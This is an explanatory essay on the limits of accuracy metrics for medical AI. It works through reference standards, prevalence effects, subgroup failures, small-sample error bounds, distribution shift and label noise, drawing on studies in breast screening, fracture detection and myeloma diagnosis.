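# Why accuracy metrics cannot guarantee that a medical AI system is right about an individual patient

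## What do accuracy figures measure, and when is the right answer missing?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that applies patterns from earlier patients' data to a new patient. Different systems analyze scans, estimate the risk of a future event, or write clinical text. Developers usually test a system on past cases with known answers and publish the result as an accuracy figure, which may be the percentage correct or a related statistic. This figure describes a group of patients, but a clinician has to decide about one patient, often before anyone knows the right answer. It is not obvious how much the group's figure helps with that decision.

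In breast cancer screening, a radiologist may read a woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as normal while the software gives the same images a high score for cancer and marks a spot. If she has no symptoms, has not had a biopsy, and is not due for another screening for two years, there is no result yet to show whether the software is right.

Cases like hers have ended in very different ways. *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a 41-year-old whose screening images looked negative to the reader. Ten months later she came in with a lump that proved to be a grade 3 invasive cancer. When researchers then ran an AI algorithm on the original images, it marked a suspicious lesion in that breast, with high scores of 81 and 75 on the two views. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* (Martiniussen,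 Bergan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite outcome in Norway. In 252 examinations, two AI models both ranked the images in their top 5% for risk, two radiologists both scored them as normal, and no cancer followed over two more screening rounds. The researchers reviewed 120 of these examinations and found that the AI marks mostly pointed to calcifications, small calcium deposits that are common in women with and without cancer.

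In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) offered MRI scans to Swedish women whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative but whose AI scores fell in the top 6.9%. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 36 of the 559 women who were scanned, or about 6 in 100. Another 24 had findings that called for a biopsy, but doctors could not find the spot again to perform it. The researchers classed those 24 as "incomplete rather than benign" and scheduled more scans over two years. Their tool also scores underlying risk and how well the breast tissue could hide a tumour, so the 6 in 100 may not carry over to other software. A rate like that is a decent reason to offer a woman an MRI, but nobody can tell from it whether she has cancer.

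### How a system is tested

Developers divide a collection of past cases into three parts. They train the system on one part, adjust it on another, and hold back the third for testing. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, call a test on held-back cases from the same source "internal testing" and a test on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital, "external testing". They also want researchers to state whether they divided the data by patient or by image. If images of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, the test becomes too easy.

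Every test case needs a label, which is the answer the system's output is compared with. The label comes from a procedure called the reference standard, such as a biopsy, some years of follow-up, or a panel of experts. The testers run the system on all the cases, compare each output with its label, and average the results.

Machine-learning researchers often call the labels "ground truth". Tejani and colleagues advise against the term because it suggests that somebody knows the absolute truth, when the label "may be uncertain". Ground truth is the fact that makes an output right or wrong for a given patient, whether or not anyone can find it out, while a label is whatever some procedure produced.

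How far a reference label can differ from the patient's true condition depends on the procedure used to set it, and in imaging that procedure is often another reading of the images. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) compared software with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546 of them. A chest radiologist then reviewed the disputed scans and agreed with the original report in all but two. The software may have been wrong that often, or the radiologists may share reading habits that led them to the same mistakes, and another radiologist's opinion can't show which. Studies that use follow-up may not have it for every patient. In *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence* (2026), a radiologist used AI to re-read patients' scans from before the examination at which a malignant spinal lesion was reported.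 For five of the 12 lesions that this reading caught early, there was no follow-up after that examination, so the label "malignant" was based on the examination's report and the reviewing radiologist's judgement.

What an accuracy figure measures also depends on the procedure used to decide the right answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (2026) explains that developers of a model that detects blocked heart arteries from an electrocardiogram might train it against the diagnosis doctors recorded when the patient arrived, an X-ray of the arteries, or a later expert verdict on the case. A claim that the model "detects 90% of blockages" would mean something different with each choice.

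### One table, six figures

Suppose testers run a system on 1,000 past patients. According to the reference standard, 50 are ill and 950 are healthy. The system flags 45 of the ill patients and 95 of the healthy ones.

| | Label: ill | Label: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases in which output and label match. Here that is 45 + 855 = 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. A system that never flagged anybody would score higher, at 95%.

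*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom the system flags: 45 of 50, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves alone: 855 of 950, again 90%. (Labels have a sensitivity too. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* mentions a dental label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope.)

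Calculating sensitivity requires knowing who is ill, but a clinician knows only whether the system flagged the patient. Two other figures start from what the clinician knows. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 45 of 140, or about 32%. *Negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, here 855 of 860, or 99.4%. Although sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, about two in three flags are false alarms because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1. Both predictive values would change if the disease were more or less common.

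The sixth figure is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, or AUROC or AUC for short. Most systems produce a score, and somebody picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more of the ill but also flags more of the healthy. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold, and the AUROC summarizes the curve in one number. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking.

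The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. In 45 × 855 = 38,475 (81%), the system flagged the ill patient and not the healthy one, so the order is right. In 5 × 95 = 475 (1%), it did the reverse, so the order is wrong. In the remaining 18%, it flagged both patients or neither, and the order depends on scores that aren't in the table. The system's AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99.

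Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, it can stay high while the scores themselves are useless. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. In a test on 894 women its AUROC was 0.91. Divide all its probabilities by 100 and the AUROC is still 0.91, but now the model would advise against advanced cancer surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk. (Whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies is a separate property, calibration.)

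The AUROC also does not set the threshold, which is a medical choice. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds from 5% to 40%. Across that range, the same model would produce quite different figures in the table above.

### What clinicians now use

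Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, sort clinical AI into diagnostic, predictive, generative, operational (scheduling, staffing) and patient-facing tools, and the accuracy figures reported for them differ widely. For image readers, these are mostly sensitivity and specificity. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, in 2018 after a trial of 900 people found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026). Many devices have less published evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 691 cleared by 2023, 77% of them in radiology. Only 53% had any reported study details, and where a sample size was available, the median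 was 300 patients, which would include 15 ill patients at the disease rate in the table above. A few image readers now have randomized trials. In one trial of 105,934 women, 1.55 per 1,000 had cancers found between screenings with AI-supported reading, compared with 1.76 with the usual two readers, as HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reported. Risk models are usually reported with an AUROC, which can be much lower on data from outside the developer's own. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an external test of the Epic Sepsis Model, in use at hundreds of US hospitals, where the AUROC was 0.63 and the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Language models draft notes and messages, summarize records and suggest diagnoses. Their developers tend to advertise scores on medical exam questions, and Science News' *Medical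 AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data.

### Four ways for the answer to be missing

All the figures in the 1,000-patient example come from testing, where every case has a label, but the next patient has no label yet. The clinician can tell from the presence or absence of a flag which row of the table the patient belongs in, but nobody yet knows which column. A flagged patient could resemble the 45 or the 95. The reason the answer is missing varies from case to case, and so does what anyone could do about it.

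Sometimes the right answer doesn't exist yet when the prediction is made. One model that Van Calster and colleagues mention predicts whether patients who are having an obstructing colon cancer removed will end up with a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which stool leaves the body. No test on the day of the operation could reveal the outcome, which normally becomes known only after the decision has been made. If the surgeon changes the plan because of the prediction and the patient avoids a stoma, nobody learns whether the prediction would have come true under the original plan.

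In other cases the fact already exists, but finding it out puts a burden on the patient. In endometriosis, tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. The traditional reference standard is surgery, with or without histology, and *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026) points out that even this has known limitations. A gynaecologist who doubts an AI reading of an MRI scan could operate to check, but doctors want good scan readings largely so that they can spare patients the operation. The woman with the marked mammogram is mostly in the same position. A biopsy could settle what the spot is, if the doctors can find it, but it would cause some pain and worry and cost money.

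Even a biopsy that found cancer could not show whether that cancer would ever have troubled her. Martiniussen and colleagues define overdiagnosis as the detection of breast cancers that would not have become clinically apparent in the woman's lifetime without screening. This definition depends on a counterfactual, and once surgeons remove the tumour, no amount of follow-up can show what it would have done if left alone. Similarly, a patient who takes one drug will never know how the other would have worked. Randomized trials get around the problem for groups by giving similar groups different treatment and comparing the results. The mammography trial could therefore estimate a difference of about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, but it could not identify a woman who would have had one under the other kind of reading.

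Finally, the category itself may be partly a matter of convention. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Diagnosis requires, among other things, that plasma cells from a single clone make up at least 10% of the bone marrow, which somebody has to assess by counting cells under a microscope. Plasma cells range gradually from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists disagree about the borderline ones. In Gitau's view, neither of two disagreeing experts is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. A classifier might give such a cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a precursor B-cell, then report "plasma cell". If it labels enough borderline cells this way, the patient's plasma cell percentage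 reaches the 10% threshold.

Gitau seems right to conclude that 94% accuracy against labels of this kind does not mean the outputs match clinical reality 94% of the time. He also holds that correctness here is coherence with a professional standard, not correspondence with a mind-independent reality. That is harder to accept for the disease as a whole, because whether this patient's bones will weaken over the next few years does not depend on how haematologists draw their categories, and a count that helps predict it tracks something real. His view is more plausible for a single borderline cell. A sharper image or a third expert might add information, but if the standard doesn't specify which borderline cells count as plasma cells, there may be no further fact about the cell for the software to get right.

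## What does a test result over many patients say about the next one?

A clinician who trusts an output because the system is 95% accurate is reasoning that 95% of the system's outputs were right, this is one of its outputs, so it is probably right. Philosophers call this a statistical syllogism, an argument from what holds for most members of a group to a conclusion about a single member. True premises only make its conclusion likely, whereas they guarantee the conclusion of a deductive syllogism (all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal).

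Suppose a system gave the right answer in 950 of 1,000 cases. A doctor goes through the same cases one at a time, repeats the argument word for word for each, and accepts every output. Her premises are true every time, but she still accepts 50 wrong outputs.

Testing the system on more patients measures its accuracy more precisely, but doesn't show whether its output for the next patient is right. If the system is right in 95% of 1,000 test cases, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. With 100,000 cases, the margin falls to about 0.14 points, which only gives better evidence that one output in twenty is wrong.

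Even the "probably" is justified only if the patient resembles a random draw from the tested population and the clinician knows nothing else that bears on whether this output is right. If a scan is blurred, and the system does worse on blurred scans, 95% is too high for that scan. Neither condition holds exactly in a real clinic.

### The output is already further information

The clinician always knows at least one more thing, namely what the output was. In the earlier 1,000-patient example, the accuracy was 90% but only 32% of the flags were right. That share changes with prevalence (how common the disease is among the patients who take the test). Here is the same system in three settings, with 1,000 patients in each:

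| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right | Non-flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | 95.5% | 90% |

The accuracy is 90% in every row, although a flag is nearly always wrong at 1% prevalence and usually right at 30%.

The likelihood ratio makes this calculation quick. The system flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so the ratio is 9, and a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 9. At 5% prevalence, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19, which is a probability of 9/28, or 32%. At 30% prevalence, it raises them from 3:7 to 27:7, which is a probability of 79%.

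In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Versus Musculoskeletal Radiologists*, Ferreira Branco, Botti and colleagues (2026) tested BoneView, an FDA-cleared program that looks for fractures on X-rays, on 701 foot and ankle examinations from an emergency department in Geneva. It flagged 302 of them, and 237 of those flags (78%) were right. But 45.5% of the examinations showed a fracture, which is more than most emergency departments see, and the researchers warn against applying predictive values such as that 78% to other settings. If the software kept the same sensitivity (74.3%) and specificity (83.0%) in a clinic where 10% of patients had a fracture, only about 33% of its flags would be right. Assuming the same sensitivity is optimistic, because sensitivity can change with prevalence. Where a disease is more common, patients may also have more advanced forms of it, which are easier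 to spot.

In the earlier example, a system that flagged nobody would have had the higher accuracy, and the same was true in a real study. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) trained three models on US survey data to predict whether somebody had ever misused prescription opioids, which 11.7% of the respondents had. The most accurate model scored 86.7% but missed 61.5% of the people who had misused opioids. Answering "no" for everybody would have scored 88.3%.

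### Averages can hide a group of patients

The clinician may also know something that places the patient in a group for which the system works badly. A system that is right for 97% of 950 patients and 57% of another 50 is right in 0.97 × 950 + 0.57 × 50 = 950 of 1,000 cases, or 95% overall. On a yes-or-no question, the 57% accuracy for the smaller group is little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

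Even a system that was wrong about all of the 50 would score 95% if it was right about all of the 950. In general, if the overall error rate is *e* and a subgroup makes up a share *s* of the patients, the error rate in the subgroup can be as high as *e*/*s*. If *s* is no bigger than *e*, the system could be wrong about every patient in the subgroup.

The Geneva data include a group like this. Injuries to the Chopart joint, which runs across the middle of the foot, are easy to miss on X-rays because the bones overlap. BoneView's accuracy for these injuries was 98.0%, but it missed 11 of the 29. Accuracy was still high because the other 672 examinations showed no Chopart injury, and the software raised a false alarm in only three of them. The missed injuries were mostly subtle breaks or bones that had barely moved, where a second check would be most useful.

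Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, found a more extreme pattern in weaker systems. They asked five open models that answer in text 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. The best model answered 69.8% correctly. It found 95% of the cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung has lost its air, but also wrongly reported atelectasis in about 68% of the images without it. It found only 38% of the cases of pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung that can kill within hours. Two other models found none of the 432 pneumothoraces, and none of 432 in a second dataset where radiologists had outlined each one. These models also gave fluent explanations for their wrong answers, such as describing the lungs as fully inflated. Both scored barely above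 chance overall, so their averages already showed that they performed poorly. The 69.8% model is the better warning, because somebody might choose it based on its overall score.

A clinician who knew these figures could allow for them, but only if someone had thought to check the right group. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on past screening images from 115,973 women at five UK services. They saw no worrying differences by age, ethnicity or deprivation, but the results did vary by X-ray machine. The software would have recalled 10.9% of women for more tests based on images from one manufacturer's newer model, compared with 6.3% on the same manufacturer's older model. Another mammography study, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep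 learning-based classification*, found that architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers allowed for breast density, race and age.

### No errors in 300 cases

Even a perfect test score doesn't show that a system never makes errors. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a perfect score less likely still, so after 300 cases without a mistake, 1% is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate.

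The general version is called the rule of three: after *n* cases with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no harmful events does not show that a treatment causes none.

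According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups. Suppose a system found all 15 of the ill patients in a typical 300-patient test of an FDA-cleared device. Fifteen patients are too few for the shortcut, but the full formula gives an upper limit of 18% on the share of ill patients the system misses. It could miss nearly one in five and still have a reasonable chance of a perfect score.

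Very large studies have the same difficulty when researchers divide them into subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Only 35 positive cases came from one manufacturer's machines. Sensitivity for that group was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI as a second reader than with human readers, but the confidence interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference.

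Small numbers can also make a system look worse on a subgroup than it is. BoneView found 18 of 29 Chopart injuries, which gives a 95% interval for its sensitivity of about 44% to 77%. That range includes its 74.3% sensitivity for fractures in general, so the software may be no worse at Chopart injuries than at other fractures. The radiologists found 24 of the 29, but that difference could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and Ferreira Branco and colleagues say that the group was too small.

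Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complain in their editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that developers usually publish accuracy figures to two or three decimal places with no interval. The interval may be more useful than the accuracy figure to a clinician with one of these rarer patients.

### Another hospital, a later year

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the patients the system will be used on later. Past patients from other hospitals are not a random sample of those patients.

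The retrospective test of Google's mammography software used images from 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran the software on new images at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services, without letting it influence anybody's care. They had set its threshold using the older data. After about two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUROC was 0.98 in both the old data and the new, so the software was still good at ranking images by suspicion, but the old threshold was too low for the new images.

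This changed how likely a flag was to indicate cancer. Over the whole London study, screening found cancer in 0.83% of the women at the second service. If the rate was the same in those first weeks, at most about 7% of the software's flags could have been for such a cancer, even if it flagged every woman who had one. For a reader who recalls 5.3% of women, the maximum is about 16%. Because the researchers were monitoring the software, they could raise its threshold, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They also found that recall rates varied a lot from week to week, which would make a smaller shift hard to notice.

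Threshold problems are fairly easy to repair, but a system that has learned the wrong thing is harder to fix. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes networks that researchers trained in 2021 to detect a viral respiratory infection on chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-back images, but they relied partly on laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show left and right. These markers happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data but not at new hospitals, where the networks' performance fell by about half.

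The paper then describes a hypothetical misleading feature that accompanies the disease in every population anyone can test. The system's accuracy would be high in all of them, and comparing its outputs with outcomes could not reveal that it relied on the wrong feature. Someone would have to suspect the feature for other reasons and look for patients in whom the feature or the disease occurs without the other, such as those in a ward that X-rays everyone, sick or healthy, in the same position.

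Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found signs that such shortcuts are common. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four public collections, then tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Overall, models that did better on the original data also tended to do better on the new images (a correlation of 0.86). An algorithm then searched the new images for a subset where this pattern did not hold. It found one with 55,000 images, where the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original data tended to do worse.

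The correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency across many models, not the error rate of any one of them. It therefore doesn't establish the claim by Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, in Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model could be the worst one for 6 to 75% of the new data. The algorithm also searched for images that would produce a negative correlation, although the researchers confirmed the pattern on models that it hadn't used in the search. The result is still a reason not to choose software simply because it has the best score at the developer's own hospital.

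The amount of accuracy a system loses on data from a new setting varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies, and in all six the system did worse on outside data. One model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%, but another's specificity fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients, while its sensitivity hardly changed. If 5% of patients had the condition, that fall would cut the share of flagged patients who actually had it from 43% to 13%. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* describes one model that lost 2.3% of its accuracy and another whose balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 78.9% to 59.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

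A clinician usually can't find out which kind of system she has. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* looked at 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, and only 21 tested their model on patients from elsewhere. Another 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test. Cabitza and colleagues suggest treating an accuracy figure without a proper outside test as an upper bound. That seems a sensible default, but a hospital still won't know how far below the bound its own accuracy will fall.

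### What else should a clinician go on?

If nothing else is known about a woman, the accuracy figures for Google's software are a good reason to take a flag on her images seriously. In the retrospective test, the software identified 54.1% of the women who had cancer or developed it over the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human readers. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. A doctor who ignored these figures would have to rely on her own impression, which also has an error rate, probably one that nobody has measured.

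A patient's differences from other patients undermine the accuracy figure only if they affect whether the output is right. For example, the patient may have been scanned on an unusual machine or have an injury that the software tends to miss. Some critics object that every patient is unique, and the University of Southampton's *Unlocking the clinical potential of AI* (2023), which summarizes a comment in *Nature Medicine*, says that maximizing accuracy does not properly account for this. But the patients in drug trials were all unique too, and doctors are right to use the results.

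Washton and Toma go further and say that these models cannot confirm a diagnosis, because aggregate data will never describe every patient. This is too strong, since doctors confirm diagnoses every day with laboratory tests, which also have error rates. Whether a model's output can confirm a diagnosis depends on how likely the diagnosis was beforehand and how much the output changes that probability.

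For example, 29 of the 701 examinations in Geneva, or about 4%, showed a Chopart injury. Among those where the software reported no Chopart injury, 1.6% had one anyway. That is reassuring for a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing else. But if a patient can't put weight on the foot and is sore over exactly that joint, the doctor might put the chance of a Chopart injury at 30% before looking at the output. Deciding which group of similar patients that 30% should come from is itself difficult. If the software then reports no Chopart injury, the chance falls to about 14%, and if it flags one, the chance rises to about 98%.

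These numbers are rough because they are based on only 29 injuries and three false alarms, and they depend on the software doing equally well on patients whom a doctor already suspects of having the injury. Still, a flag makes the injury almost certain for this patient, while without a flag the patient has about a one in seven chance of an injury that can lead to arthritis if untreated. At those odds, many doctors would want a CT scan before sending the patient home.

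## How sound are the reference answers behind an accuracy figure?

The odds for the patient with the sore foot, like all the earlier figures, came from counting how often outputs matched labels, and labels can be wrong. A doctor who relies on figures from bad labels may trust the next output too much or too little, depending on how people made the labels and whether the software makes the same mistakes they did.

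### How people make labels

Biopsies have limits as a source of reference answers, even though they seem the firmest because someone examines the tissue itself. The needle removes only some of the tissue, a pathologist still has to interpret it, and doctors mostly order biopsies for patients they are already worried about. Even a correct biopsy label can't show whether a cancer was overdiagnosed, and *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, found that none of the 12 studies it examined for overdiagnosis explicitly reported how much there was.

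Instead of doing a needle biopsy, testers can follow the patient and label the original scan healthy if no cancer appears within two or three years. However, some patients move away, a slow tumour may take longer to appear than the study lasts, and a cancer that appears in the third year may not have existed when the scan was taken.

Developers who need hundreds of thousands of labels often use software to extract them from doctors' reports. This costs less than labelling by hand, but the labels omit whatever the doctor missed or didn't mention, and the software has to turn phrases like "cannot exclude pneumonia" into a yes or a no. The records can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, describe how US doctors are more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients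 with mood symptoms than in white patients with similar symptoms, who more often receive the arguably correct diagnosis of mood disorder. A model trained on these records would probably repeat the pattern, and a test against the same records would count the repeated diagnoses as correct.

The last common source is a panel of experts. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, three experienced pathologists each read 240 breast slides independently, marked the regions that supported their diagnoses, and then agreed on one diagnosis per slide over several meetings and webinars. Few projects have the resources for that, so many take a majority vote or ask a third expert to break ties. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that the tie-breaker's answer is only one more opinion,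 because a different tie-breaker might have chosen the other side. Gitau adds that a majority vote leaves no record that a case was borderline. When one person labels all the cases, the model learns that person's version of the standard.

### A count that decides a diagnosis

Small disagreements can add up, as in Gitau's example of the plasma cell count in multiple myeloma. Suppose a haematologist looks at 500 cells from a patient's bone marrow and finds 45 clear plasma cells and 12 borderline ones. If she leaves out the borderline cells, the count is 9%, just under the 10% threshold. If she includes them, it is 11.4%.

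Gitau says that experts disagree about such slides often enough to change some diagnoses, but the study he cites on observer differences is about breast biopsies. Much of the evidence from bone marrow compares ways of counting, and it suggests a bigger problem than borderline cells. A haematologist can count plasma cells in a smear, which is marrow fluid spread on glass, or in a core biopsy, which is a solid piece of marrow. In *Biological properties of bone marrow plasma cells influence their recovery*, 145 cases had a count below 10% on the smear, but 108 of them (74%) had 10% or more on the biopsy. The other 93 cases had 10% or more on both. In *Comparison of plasma cell bone marrow counts by different methods*, 37 of 67 patients were put in a different group by at least one of the four methods than by the others.

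*Advances in estimating plasma cells in bone marrow* explains why smears tend to give low counts. Plasma cells may not come loose from the particles of marrow, and the needle can miss them because myeloma is patchy. In one study it describes, the mean count was 10.6% on smears and 23.1% on samples stained for CD138, a protein that marks plasma cells. Smear counts also vary by chance, because they usually cover only 200 to 500 cells. If exactly 10% of the cells in a marrow are plasma cells, a count of 200 could easily give anything from 6% to 14%, even if the haematologist classifies every cell correctly.

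A classifier could therefore match the experts on every cell in a smear and still put the patient on the wrong side of the threshold. Its accuracy on cells would not reveal this, because the labels come from the same smear. But a miscount doesn't always change the diagnosis. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2017) note in *Discrepancies between the percentage of plasma cells in bone marrow aspiration* that the criteria also include the amount of an abnormal protein and signs of damage such as anaemia and bone lesions.

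Experts can also agree closely when the material is good. In *Deep Learning Accurately Quantifies Plasma Cell Percentages on CD138-Stained Bone Marrow Samples* (Fu, Guenther and colleagues, 2022), two pathologists marked cells on the same small patches of stained biopsy. The correlation between their percentages was about 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. The stain makes plasma cells easier to tell apart from other cells, so some of the disagreement about smears may come from the smears rather than the people reading them.

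### How often experts disagree

The breast study that Gitau cites is still one of the most careful measurements of expert disagreement. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared US pathologists' diagnoses with those agreed on by a panel of three experts. The panel had diagnosed invasive cancer in 10% of the cases, ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) in 30%, atypical hyperplasia (an overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells) in 30%, and harmless changes in the rest, according to EBSCO's *Atypical Hyperplasia on Breast Biopsy may be Misinterpreted by Experienced Pathologists*. The researchers randomly assigned 126 pathologists to one of four sets of 60 cases, with one slide per case, and 115 finished.

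The pathologists agreed with the panel in 5,194 of 6,900 readings, or 75.3%. *Progress in Medicine* (2015) reports that agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia. The 75.3% would probably be higher in an ordinary clinic, because Elmore and colleagues' test sets contained so much atypia. The 48% is harder to attribute to the mix of cases, and a pathologist might want software's help with findings like atypia.

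The panel's own level of agreement is perhaps more relevant to AI, because panels like this one produce labels. HealthDay reported that before their discussions, all three experts agreed on the diagnosis in only 75% of cases. On average, each expert's first diagnosis matched the final consensus about 90% of the time, so a developer who had hired just one of them would have got a different label for about one slide in ten.

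Discussion doesn't always produce an answer either. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathology experts from the UK and Ireland read slides from ten biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree, then needed two online meetings to review them again. The researchers had chosen women whose later excisions and first follow-up mammograms showed no cancer, so the women's outcomes could not have settled whether the original cells were atypical.

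The pattern is similar for another protein, PD-L1, which pathologists measure in lung cancer to help choose drugs. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells that carried it, and cut-offs of 1% and 50% divided the estimates into categories. All three put the tumour in the same category in 124 of 199 cases (62%), although their estimates differed by only 8 percentage points on average. A small difference can change the category when the true share is near a cut-off.

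Grading written answers from language models is less clear-cut for doctors, because a clinical question may have several good answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) measured how often physicians' scores agreed. On four of its tasks, agreement ranged from 67% on a set of landmark diagnostic cases to 92% on published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers also used language models as graders, and on three of these tasks the best model agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other (82% compared with 77% on one of them). That doesn't make the model a better judge of medicine, because a grader that always gives the most popular score will agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with each other, whether or not that score is right.

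Percentage agreement also counts agreement by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) reports alphas from 0.46, which the researchers rated poor, to 0.85 for reviewers who judged AI answers. One reviewer commented that, for one of the systems, they had answered the last question as if it asked "would you consider changing your clinical practice". Some disagreement about AI answers may therefore come from different readings of the questions.

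### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test has two possible answers and its labels are right for 90% of patients. A perfect system would score 90%, because it would disagree with every wrong label.

Now suppose a second system is right for 95% of patients and its errors are independent of the errors in the labels. It matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%), because with only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same. Its score is 86%. A third system that has learned to imitate the labellers, including their mistakes, scores 100%, although it is right for only 90% of patients.

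| System | Right about the patient | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Good, with unrelated errors | 95% | 86% |
| Copies the labellers | 90% | 100% |

Somebody who chose by score would pick the worst of the three.

If the labels are right with probability *q* and the system with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the score is *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). Solving for *a* gives a true accuracy of (score + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1). If the labels are 90% right, a score of 86% gives a true accuracy of 0.76 / 0.80, or 95%. A score of 94%, like the one in Gitau's paper, gives 105%, which is impossible. So with labels that are 90% right, a system that scores 94% on a large test must make some of the same mistakes as the labellers.

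Its true accuracy could then be anywhere from 84% to 96% with the same score. It is 96% if the label was wrong in every case where the system and label differed, which was 6% of cases. It is 84% if the system was wrong in all of those cases and also matched every wrong label.

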